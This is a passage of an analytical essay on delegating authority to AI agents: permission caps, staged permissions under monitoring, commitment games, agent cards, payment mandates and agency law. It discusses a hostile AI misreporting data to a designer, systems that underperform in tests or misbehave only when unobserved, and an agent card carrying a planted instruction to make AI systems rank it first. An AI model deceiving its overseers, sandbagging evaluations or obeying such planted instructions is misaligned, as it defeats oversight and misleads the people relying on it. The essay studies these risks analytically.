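If 40% of patients need treatment, the AI has more room to lie. Suppose the designer shares an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and everyone in the smaller group needs treatment. A hostile AI could claim that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim matches the overall rate in the designer's data, and the designer wrongly treats the larger group, which is 60% of patients.

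| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Best-case payoff | Worst-case payoff | Best choice when the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |

The remaining group, at just under 20%, is too large for the AI to claim that half of it needs treatment. The middle option therefore gives half of the possible benefit with only a third of the possible harm.

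Fudenberg and Liang suggest interpreting the weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned. This use of a probability is cautious, because the worst case assumes that the attribute predicts the need for treatment perfectly and that the AI knows exactly how. The best case is equally extreme. Most attributes would probably give a hostile AI less power to do harm, and a helpful one less power to do good, than these cases assume. The protection also depends on the designer having the right figure for the whole population.

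### Widening permissions in stages

So far we have assumed that the owner sets permissions only once. If the owner can revise them, the prospect of wider permissions later gives the agent a reason to behave well now. This is the central incentive in Tian's model, where the agent's reports, its actions and the evidence from monitoring all affect what the owner allows in the next period.

Suppose an agent could gain 6 by misusing its current permissions. The owner would respond to any misuse it noticed by cancelling a planned extension worth 1 to the agent each month, starting next month. If the agent values each month at nine tenths of the month before, the extension is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9 in total. The threat of losing it prevents misuse only if the owner would notice at least two thirds of the time. Better monitoring therefore allows an owner to grant riskier permissions earlier.

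Tian finds two reasons for an owner to restrict an agent more than it would with full information. The first is that the agent knows more about itself than the owner does. In the main worked case, the agent's characteristics change gradually, so its initial knowledge becomes less relevant and this restriction shrinks by a constant proportion each period. If 80% of the restriction remains after each period, about a third is left after five. The second reason is that the owner cannot see the agent's actions. This restriction does not necessarily shrink, because it depends on whether the available rewards are strong enough to make the agent follow its instructions. Permissions may therefore widen at first and later have to narrow.

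In this model, more informative monitoring never leaves the owner worse off if the owner can ignore what it learns. Revealing all the evidence might leave the owner worse off, because the agent's behaviour depends on what it expects the owner to do with that evidence. The owner might get better behaviour by disclosing only some of it.

Granting permissions in stages as the agent demonstrates more capability also meets the condition from the cap model, because the agent never gains by looking weak. But the deterrent weakens near the last stage, as it does near the end of a series of small transactions, so the owner should be able to revoke even the widest permissions.

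### Do AI systems have preferences of this kind?

All these models assume that an AI system chooses whatever best serves some set of preferences. Bergemann and colleagues offer several interpretations of these preferences. Taken literally, they are whatever the system's training reinforced. They can also be read as a compact summary of choices that are consistent with one another. Competition might also push systems towards consistency, because others can exploit an agent whose choices contradict each other.

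Two studies cited by Bergemann and colleagues give some support to the descriptive interpretation. In a 2023 study by Chen and co-authors, GPT's choices about how to divide a budget often passed standard tests of consistency. In a 2025 study by Mazeika and co-authors, larger models' choices between pairs of options were more consistent and better fitted a single scale of value.

A system doesn't have to understand its situation to behave strategically. If developers retrain or remove systems they catch misbehaving, the systems that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Kovařík and colleagues make a similar point with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests. The cars had no desires, but their test results still weren't typical of their emissions.

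Besides consistent choices, the cap model requires that the system have the same preferences in the test and in later use, and that its behaviour in the test respond to the permissions that will follow. If it doesn't respond, the owner can tighten the cap for capable systems without giving them a reason to look weak.

In the earlier example where the more capable system was also more biased, the better rule depends on whether that system shows its full ability. Separate caps lead to an average loss of 0.047 if it does and 0.065 if it underperforms, while the single cap leads to 0.057 either way. Separate caps are therefore better unless the system would underperform more than about 56% of the time. An owner who assumes every system is strategic may give up a useful test unnecessarily.

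Bergemann and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's measured preferences can depend on its prompt, so their results should be read as applying to a system with a given set of instructions. If an owner tests an agent, sets a cap, and then rewrites the agent's instructions, the new instructions may change the bias that the cap was meant to control.

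## Does an owner gain by visibly limiting its AI agent?

The limits an owner sets also affect how other people deal with its agent. Being unable to give way can be an advantage in bargaining, as Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, whose board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, the buyer gets the house at that price. An agent authorised to pay more might have done so.

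The limit helps only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing, and the seller may hold out for a price that the agent cannot pay.

A known limit can also hurt the buyer if the seller has already made a binding commitment to a higher price, because then there is no sale. Suppose the two would settle at $18,000 if neither were committed, and a committed seller insists on $19,000. (The $18,000 is an assumption added to Schelling's example.) Limiting the agent to $16,000 saves the buyer $2,000 if the seller is uncommitted, but costs the buyer the $1,000 gain from buying at $19,000 if the seller is committed. The limit therefore benefits the buyer on average as long as the chance that the seller has already committed is below two thirds.

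The seller may also try to get the limit lifted. In another of Schelling's examples, the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An AI agent's spending limit is usually easier to change than a board's decision. A seller who knows that the owner can raise the limit in a minute can tell the agent to ask the owner to do so.

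### Giving up the power to cheat

A limit can also make a promise believable. Schelling points out that without the legal "right" to be sued, nobody would lend a company money or sign a contract with it. The power to reverse payments causes an owner the same trouble in the custom-order example. While the supplier knows the agent has this power, both sides get 2. If the owner publicly gives it up, (3, 3) becomes an equilibrium. The owner loses any chance of getting 4, but an informed supplier would never have let it get 4.

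The owner could also give up other options. In each row below, the supplier knows exactly which orders the agent can still place.

| Orders the agent can still place | Equilibrium payoffs (agent, supplier) |
|---|---|
| Standard, paid custom, reversed custom | (2, 2) |
| Standard, paid custom | (3, 3) or (2, 2) |
| Paid custom only | (3, 3) |
| Paid custom, reversed custom | (1, 2) |

If the agent can place only paid custom orders, the supplier gets 3 by making the goods in advance and 2 by keeping to stock. This removes the equilibrium in which both sides play safe. But if the supplier misunderstands and keeps to stock, the owner gets 1 instead of 2. Giving up the standard order while keeping the power to reverse is a mistake, because the supplier then keeps to stock and the agent has no safe order to fall back on.

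Economists have studied the general case, in which players limit their own options. In Renou's *Commitment games* (2009), players first commit to some of their strategies and then play the game that remains. Bade, Haeringer and Renou's *Bilateral commitment* (2009) describes which results two players can reach by ruling out actions over several stages.

A one-sided restriction is enough in the custom-order example because the supplier does not want to exploit a harmless agent. It is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. If one player publicly gives up cheating, the other still gains by cheating it. Each player could instead promise to give up cheating on condition that the other does too. Renou also shows that when players repeat the dilemma a fixed number of times, being able to commit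 can lead to an efficient result.

### Instructions that rivals can see

An owner can also commit its agent by changing the agent's goal, which economists call strategic delegation. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied owners who write incentive contracts for their firms' managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners reward managers for extra output as well as for profit.

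For example, in a hypothetical market, two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each firm's AI agent maximises profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now one owner publicly instructs its agent to count every unit sold as worth 3 more than the money it brings in. That agent makes 6 units. The rival's agent expects this and cuts its output to 3, so the first owner's profit rises to 18 and the rival's falls to 9.

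But the rival's owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the best instruction given the other's, each adds 2.4 per unit, each agent makes 4.8 units, and each firm earns only about 11.5. Both owners would have been better off if neither could show the other its instructions, but their customers would have been worse off, paying 4 per unit instead of 2.4.

Fershtman and Judd find the opposite distortion when firms with differing products compete on price. Each owner rewards its manager for extra sales by less than those sales add to profit. The manager is then slower to cut prices, so the rival can keep its prices up too. Here, visible instructions help both owners at their customers' expense.

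With the right contracts, owners can do much better than in the output example. *Observable Contracts*, by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, shows that if everyone knows the contracts between players and their agents, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium in which everyone responds sensibly at every stage. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

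### Instructions that nobody else can see

If the rival cannot see the instruction to make more, the owner has a reason to withdraw it. With the rival making 3 units, the first firm would earn most by making 4.5 units, for a profit of 20.25 instead of 18. The rival can work this out, so it doesn't cut its output to 3, and both firms go back to making 4 units. Trust broke down for the same reason when owners chose permissions that suppliers couldn't see.

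Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a hidden contract can never commit an agent if everyone knows both that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting it to work hard.

Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. An owner may then write terms into the contract purely to control its own agent, and those terms may also commit the agent in its dealings with others. A supplier may therefore be able to infer from the owner's interests that an AI agent has a limit, even if the supplier cannot see it. Suppose an agent that could reverse payments would sometimes do so by mistake or because it was tricked, costing its owner more than 1 per order on average. Since the power to reverse payments brings in at most 1 per order, no owner would let its agent keep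 it, and a supplier that knew this could make the goods in advance without seeing any permissions.

### A record that is sometimes wrong

Between these extremes, a supplier might see a usually accurate record of the agent's permissions. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight error eliminates the advantage of committing first.

In the custom-order example, suppose a record lists each agent as "restricted" or "unrestricted" and is wrong 10% of the time. If every owner gives up the power to reverse payments and the supplier knows this, the supplier will treat an "unrestricted" record as an error and make the goods anyway. But then the record has no effect on what the supplier does, so an owner can keep the power and collect 4. It therefore cannot be an equilibrium for every owner to give up the power and get the custom trade in return. The same is true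 even if the record is wrong only one time in a million.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on ruling out random choices. If players may randomise and the observation error is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

The custom-order example has an equilibrium of this kind. (What follows is an illustration, not a result from either paper.) The supplier makes the goods whenever it sees a "restricted" record, and with probability *t* when it sees an "unrestricted" one. An owner that gives up the power then finds the goods ready with probability 0.9 + 0.1*t*, and one that keeps it does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9*t*. As before, a custom order is worth 1 + 2*q* without the power and 1 + 3*q* with it, where *q* is the probability that the goods are ready. Owners are indifferent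 between the two when

2.8 + 0.2*t* = 1.3 + 2.7*t*, which means *t* = 0.6.

Either choice then gives the owner 2.92, almost as much as the 3 it would get with a perfect record.

The supplier will randomise after an "unrestricted" record only if exactly one third of the agents with that record can reverse payments. This happens when one owner in 19, or about 5%, keeps that power. Out of 190 owners, for example, 10 keep it and 180 give it up. The record is "unrestricted" for 9 of the 10 and, wrongly, for 18 of the 180, so 9 of the 27 "unrestricted" records are accurate. Only one of the 163 "restricted" records is wrong, so the supplier can safely make the goods for all of those.

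| How often the record is wrong | Chance that the supplier trusts an "unrestricted" agent | Share of owners that keep the power | Owner's average payoff | Supplier's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 0.5% | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 2.92 | 2.84 |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| 30% | 33% | 18% | 2.60 | 2.47 |

Commitment gradually loses value as the record becomes less accurate. Once the record is wrong more than 40% of the time, if suppliers trust anyone at all, an owner always does better by keeping the power than by giving it up, so the custom trade disappears. At every error rate, there is also an equilibrium in which suppliers ignore the record and sell only stock goods.

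The supplier trusts most of the agents recorded as dangerous because most of these records are wrong. If it refused all such agents, every owner would strictly prefer to give up the power, and the supplier would then have no reason to refuse.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extend the reply in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showing that in almost all games of this type, at least one of the equilibrium outcomes under perfect observation approximately survives small observation errors. However, Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found an exception when the player that commits must first buy something essential from a supplier that sets its own price. An owner that could restrict its agent only by buying a certificate from a payment service might be in this position.

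People don't seem to behave as Bagwell's result predicts. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game similar to his, with signals of different quality, and found no support for the result among experienced players.

Commitment can also lose its value when the record is accurate but takes some effort to read. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including models of firms that compete on output or price, if checking the leader's action takes even a little effort, everyone gets the same payoffs as if checking were impossible. If the leader is sure to keep its commitment, nobody will bother to check, and then the leader has no reason to keep it. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes.

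The custom-order example is less fragile. Suppose reading the record costs the supplier 0.1. In one equilibrium, 5% of owners keep the power to reverse payments, and the supplier reads the record one time in three. It makes the goods unless it sees that the agent has this power. Not reading the record costs the supplier 2 on 5% of orders, or 0.1 on average, the same as the cost of reading it. An owner that keeps the power finds the goods ready two times in three and gets 3 on average, the same as an owner that gives it up. The supplier gets 2.85. Occasional checks therefore preserve most of the benefit, as long as owners cannot predict them.

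### When both sides use agents

Two owners of AI agents may want to agree to limit them, but this is difficult if they disagree about what the agents would do without an agreement. In the game of Chicken, for example, each player can dare or swerve, and does best by daring while the other swerves. If each owner expects its own agent to win, neither will accept an agreement to share the gains.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that avoid this problem. The owners jointly tell their agents to consider only some of the available actions and to value the results differently than the owners do. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every owner at least as well off as in the original game, however the agents would have played it.

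Suppose two companies' agents are in a dispute, and each can press its claim or give way. If both press, they go to court and each company gets −9. If only one presses, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both give way, each gets 3. Both companies would prefer arbitration to court, because it would leave them with −2 each instead of −9. But an agent that can threaten to go to court always does better by keeping that threat, so neither agent will choose arbitration by itself. (The payoffs other than −2 come from a version of Chicken in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), but the story is an illustration.)

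Simply forbidding court could leave both companies worse off. In the equilibrium where the agents randomise, each agent presses one time in six when a clash means court, and each company's average payoff is 2.67. If forbidding court means a clash does less damage, each agent presses two times in five and the average payoff falls to 2.2.

The owners can prevent this by also telling their agents to treat a clash in arbitration as if it were worth −9. The agents then face the same choice as before and should behave the same way, but each clash leaves the companies with −2. If the agents randomise, the average rises to 2.86. If they do something else, neither company can be worse off than before, because the only change is a better result from a clash.

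### What each owner has to see

This agreement is easy to cheat on. If one owner secretly tells its agent that a clash is really worth −2, the agent will press every time. Against an opponent that still presses one time in six, this raises the cheating owner's average from 2.86 to 3.83 and cuts the other's to 0.5. Each owner therefore has to see both which actions the other's agent may take and how it values the results. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) notes that this seems to require a great deal of insight into how an agent makes its decisions.

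They instead study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. One kind is a promise not to take certain actions. Another uses a "token game", in which the players write down moves that have no effect in themselves. The players agree beforehand which real actions they will take after each combination of moves. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce such an agreement, because nobody has to look inside an agent to check whether its owner complied.

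The 2026 paper adds payments between the players. In its main example, the second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this on its own, but the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the players can agree to it and share the gain. If the first player's token move is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second player concedes and the first pays it 3.

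| Moves (first player, second player) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Dare, swerve | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Swerve, dare | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Swerve, swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Every payoff in the last column is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Changing all of a player's payoffs this way does not affect which gambles it prefers, so the players have no reason to play the token game differently. Neither does worse, however they would have played the original game. But the −2 they each get when both dare is an average. They draw lots between both really daring and both really swerving, so they may still get −9 each.

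In some versions of Chicken, the players have nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they could then sell an outsider a contract that pays out if both players dare in the token game. If both did, they would avoid the crash in reality, saving 24 in total, and pay that amount to the outsider. Daring would therefore be as bad for them as before, but they would keep the price of the contract. An outsider who expected both players to dare one time in 36 would pay up to two thirds of a unit for it. The outsider must not be able to influence the game, and the players must not make any other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

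Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to see how often safe improvements exist. Token games with payments produced improvements that were larger and substantially more frequent than those from earlier methods. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to choose, and random games may not resemble real agents' disputes.

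AI agents could make another kind of agreement possible, because they are programs that others might be able to read. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that can respond to each other's code. Each program first computes what it would do by default. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful result, and both programs are built to avoid it in this way, they switch to a result that is better for both. This requires owners to reveal their agents' code, and the code alone may not show how an agent built on a language model will behave.

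The arbitration agreement and the token games instead depend on the assumption that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. This assumption is reasonable for a player that cares only about payoffs, but less certain for a language model, whose preferences can depend on the wording of its prompt. An agent that backs down when a clash leads to "court" might press its claim when the same payoff is labelled "arbitration", and the owners' agreement would then no longer be safe.

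## How can a counterparty check an AI agent's authority, and who bears the loss if it is exceeded?

Owners who agree to limit their agents need a way to check each other's limits. A supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar AI agent also needs a way to check that agent's limits. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks a supplier for 500 custom brackets at £11 each. The manufacturer has told the agent to buy only brackets, to spend no more than £6,000 and never to reverse a payment. The supplier has not seen these instructions. Several technical tools would let it check parts of them, but each provides weaker evidence than it appears to.

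### What an agent card proves

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could find each other and hand over tasks. An agent that offers a service publishes an agent card, a small file at a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, a description, an address for requests and a list of skills. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card, and none is for limits set by the agent's owner. The shorter version in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documentation has no such field either.

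A publisher can sign its card with a secret key. As a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains, software then puts the card into a standard form and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card, so a valid signature proves that the holder of the key published this exact text. But Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about an agent's skills.

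A search of 36.1 million internet domains found only 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency service, contained an instruction for any AI system choosing between agents to make this one its top recommendation. The reviewers read only the cards and did not test the agents, so even a card judged benign may contain exaggerated claims.

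Screening software has the same limitation. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine language models check the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 doubtful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the benign ones, so a supplier that relied on it would turn away almost half of its honest contacts.

In our example, the supplier may have no card to check, because A2A requires a card from agents that offer services and the purchasing agent is a customer. Even if the manufacturer publishes a signed card, anyone can copy it, so the supplier needs separate evidence that the agent sending the order is the one the card describes.

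### What a signed grant proves

A delegated credential is a signed statement that a particular agent may do particular things until a certain date. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes a chain of such statements. Each link contains the permissions granted, any conditions, an expiry date and a signature that ties it to the previous link. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent passed the bracket order to a second agent, the supplier could follow the signatures back to the manufacturer.

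Payment mandates apply this idea to a single purchase. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in securely. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an order that the agent places on its own goes through four steps:

1. The manufacturer approves two "open" mandates, one with limits on what to buy and the other with limits on how to pay. Both contain the agent's public key. The screen on which it approves them must not depend on a language model, because AP2 treats the agent itself as a possible attacker.
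2. The supplier sends the agent a signed description of the order: 500 brackets for £5,500.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact order.
4. The supplier checks that the order is the one it offered and that it meets the limits on what to buy. The company that issues the payment details and the company that processes the payment check the limits on how to pay.

If every check succeeds, the supplier knows that the manufacturer approved limits that cover this order, but it doesn't have to learn all of those limits. The £6,000 budget can stay in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, and the agent may show each company only the limits it needs to check. The manufacturer can prove that it can afford the brackets without inviting the supplier to charge £6,000 for them. However, AP2 lets one company take on several roles, and the manufacturer loses this protection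 if the supplier processes its own payments.

The supplier also cannot tell on its own whether the agent has used the same open mandates to buy brackets elsewhere, because its checks cover only the order it received. AP2 does forbid the agent from presenting the mandates again unless the previous attempt failed.

The supplier also can't tell from the mandates whether the manufacturer can later reverse the payment, because the mandates cover only buying and paying. AP2 lets the parties use mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

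Several companies are building similar evidence into their payment systems. Mastercard has published a specification called Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how a user gives consent, while Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and merchants can check for themselves. American Express released a framework in October 2026, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that no live system uses it yet.

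All these tools work better for precise instructions than vague ones. Software can check an order against a limit of £6,000 but not against a request for "really nice" brackets. ABC Money reports that American Express may refuse claims under its planned protection against agent errors if the customer's instructions were subjective.

### Proving that a limit is enforced

So far the manufacturer has banned reversals only by instruction, but it could have software enforce the ban. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for other kinds of access. It controls MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to files, databases and online services. Each server has a list of the resources it needs, much like the permissions of a phone app, and a separate program blocks access to anything else. If a server that claims to look up places on Google Maps tries to send data to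 an unknown internet address, the connection fails.

In tests by Bühler and colleagues, the system blocked most of the attacks by the malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. They also generated permission lists automatically from the servers' source code, and the developers who replied confirmed that 80.9% of the lists needed no changes. But software of this kind cannot prevent misuse of a permitted resource. For example, if the agent makes and reverses payments through the same bank connection, a rule that allows the connection allows both.

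Even a perfectly enforced limit doesn't reassure a supplier that cannot see it. The supplier needs attestation, which is signed evidence, from a source it trusts, of what software is actually running. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, would tie a grant of authority to a particular model, version, set of instructions and configuration by using hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents. If the manufacturer rewrote the agent's instructions after issuing the receipt, the new hash would not match the old one.

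The supplier could then tell that it was no longer dealing with the same agent, even if the name hadn't changed. But a hash shows only that the instructions have changed, not what they are. The supplier also has to trust a person or device with access to the running system to compute the new hash.

### A public register of permissions

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate, and an action without one would not legally count as the company's. The AI system in charge could give other AI systems narrower powers to act for the company.

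If a public register also listed these powers, the supplier could look up whether the purchasing agent may reverse payments. More importantly, the bank could check the register and refuse a reversal request from an agent without that power. The agent would then be unable to reverse payments, even if it tried to by mistake or because somebody had tricked it. A complete register would also show when an agent lacks a power, which no demonstration can prove.

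This works only if banks must consult the register and the agent cannot use an unregistered account. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also propose an independent register, which would link every AI system to a legally responsible person or company. They argue that today's protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act.

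### Rules that the supplier sets

The supplier can also publish its own rules for visiting agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file, agent-permissions.json, in which a website lists what agents may do. The website could forbid agents from clicking certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour, or require a person's confirmation before a particular step. The supplier could use the file to ask for human approval of every custom order.

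Compliance with the file is voluntary. Marro and colleagues modelled it on robots.txt, which websites have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which pages to avoid. Major search engines generally follow robots.txt, but programs that collect as much data as possible often ignore it. Marro and colleagues expect many agents to cooperate if websites give them clear rules, which would let websites concentrate on blocking the rest. The supplier can't use the file to verify an agent's authority. The file also covers only the supplier's own website, so its rules wouldn't apply if the manufacturer reversed a payment through its bank.

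A careful supplier could therefore confirm that the manufacturer approved an order like this one and that the payment fits the budget. But without a register or evidence from the bank, it couldn't tell whether the payment is final. Its best protection may be a legal claim against the manufacturer if the payment is lost.

### When an order binds the owner

If the manufacturer is legally bound by the order, it owes the price whether or not it reverses the payment. Whether it is bound depends on the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. Courts in the United States often rely on a summary of this law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency. It defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to anything, and the Restatement's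 commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Applying agency law to an AI agent therefore involves some analogy.

A human agent can bind a principal through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told them. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would have actual authority to buy brackets for up to £6,000.

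Apparent authority can bind the manufacturer to an order that exceeds the agent's instructions. The supplier must reasonably believe that the agent has the authority, based on something the manufacturer has said or done. Suppose the agent orders brackets for £9,000. If the manufacturer paid for three earlier orders of that size without complaint, or its website tells suppliers to accept the agent's orders, the supplier has a good argument that the order is binding. The agent's own statement that its limit is £10,000 does not give the supplier that argument.

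The agent's own claims don't establish its authority, because otherwise any agent could increase its authority by lying. The principal could do nothing to prevent that, but it can control its own conduct. The principal's conduct is harder to separate from the agent's claims when the agent is an AI, because an owner may publish statements through the same system that negotiates for it. A card that the manufacturer wrote and signed looks like the manufacturer's own conduct, while a sentence that the agent makes up during a negotiation does not.

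Technical checks affect what a supplier can reasonably believe about an agent's authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that verifiable grants of authority reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. Such grants could also weaken a supplier's claim that an agent had apparent authority. A supplier that has seen a grant for brackets can hardly say it believed the agent could buy steel beams. If these grants became routine, a court might also ask why a supplier had not requested one.

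The supplier also has one fewer remedy than it would with a human agent, who can be personally liable to the other side for claiming authority they don't have. An AI agent has no money of its own, so if the order doesn't bind the manufacturer, the supplier may be left with 500 brackets that nobody else wants.

### Laws on automated contracts

Laws on electronic commerce settle the narrower question of whether machines can make a contract at all. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The manufacturer therefore can't escape the contract merely because nobody at the company read the order, but the Act doesn't settle whether the agent exceeded its authority.

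The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a 2024 United Nations text that countries can adopt as legislation, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But when a manufacturer's AI agent orders brackets, for example, the supplier could not rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the manufacturer did not expect it. An order for 500 brackets would stand, but one for 500,000 on behalf of a small workshop might not.

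Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on its answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It did not decide whether the chatbot had authority to make a contract, so the case does not prove that a company must honour whatever its AI system promises, although people sometimes cite it for that. A company that had taken reasonable care might have won.

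Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software.

More recent developments concern harm in general rather than purchases. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, claiming that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. On mistaken purchases, the analyst Michael Greenwood writes in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* that there are arguments for holding the customer,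 the agent or the merchant responsible, but no definitive ruling.

### Which payments can come back?

Who bears the loss at first depends largely on how the agent paid. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* sets out the US rules:

| Kind of payment | When it counts as authorised | What this means for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The consumer gave the agent the login or payment details, even if the agent then exceeded its instructions | The consumer will struggle to recover the money from the bank |
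| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The consumer can still dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, usually at the seller's expense |
| Wire transfer or commercial payment order | In general, the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment | The buyer is bound by the payment |

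Under these rules, the supplier can reduce the risk of a reversal by insisting on a wire transfer, even if it knows nothing about the agent's permissions. The manufacturer normally cannot get the money back from its bank by claiming that the agent exceeded its authority. The manufacturer may object to paying in advance by wire, because it could lose its money if the supplier never delivers.

The rules settle most disputes between customers and banks, but not those between an owner and the company that provides its purchasing agent. Mondaq notes that Visa requires these providers to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits and keep records. A provider that follows these rules may avoid fines from Visa, but the owner can still sue it for exceeding its authority. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to check now whether their contracts give them access to the agent's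 logs, because these disputes may depend on whether anyone can prove what the owner approved.

### How compensation changes the game

In the custom-order example, a law that makes the owner pay the supplier 3 after a reversal works like the voluntary guarantee described earlier. The owner no longer gains by reversing, so the supplier can make the goods in advance without knowing the agent's permissions. The law also covers owners that would never offer a guarantee.

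The law achieves this only if suppliers can actually collect. They may be unable to prove their case, or the owner may have no money. In the table below, the supplier either recovers 3 or gets nothing. (These figures are an illustration and ignore legal costs.)

| Chance that the supplier recovers its loss | Owner's average payoff from a reversal | Supplier's average payoff from a reversal | Highest share of custom orders ending in reversal at which the supplier should still start early |
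|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% |

An owner that cares only about its payoff prefers to pay once the chance of recovery exceeds one third. Owners then also have no reason to secretly acquire the power to reverse, which destroyed trust when they could choose their agents' permissions without the counterparty seeing them.

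But deterring owners does not stop an agent from reversing a payment by mistake, which could happen if it misreads an instruction or acts on a forged message. The supplier is safe against such mistakes only if the chance of recovery is at least two thirds, because a reversal then leaves it with an average of at least 2, the amount it would get from keeping to stock. Making the goods in advance then never has a lower average payoff than keeping to stock, just as when the agent could not reverse payments at all.

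Good records are therefore useful beyond winning individual disputes. If mandates and receipts raised the supplier's chance of proving its case from one half to two thirds, the supplier could start work early for any agent, even though it would learn nothing about reversals from the mandates.

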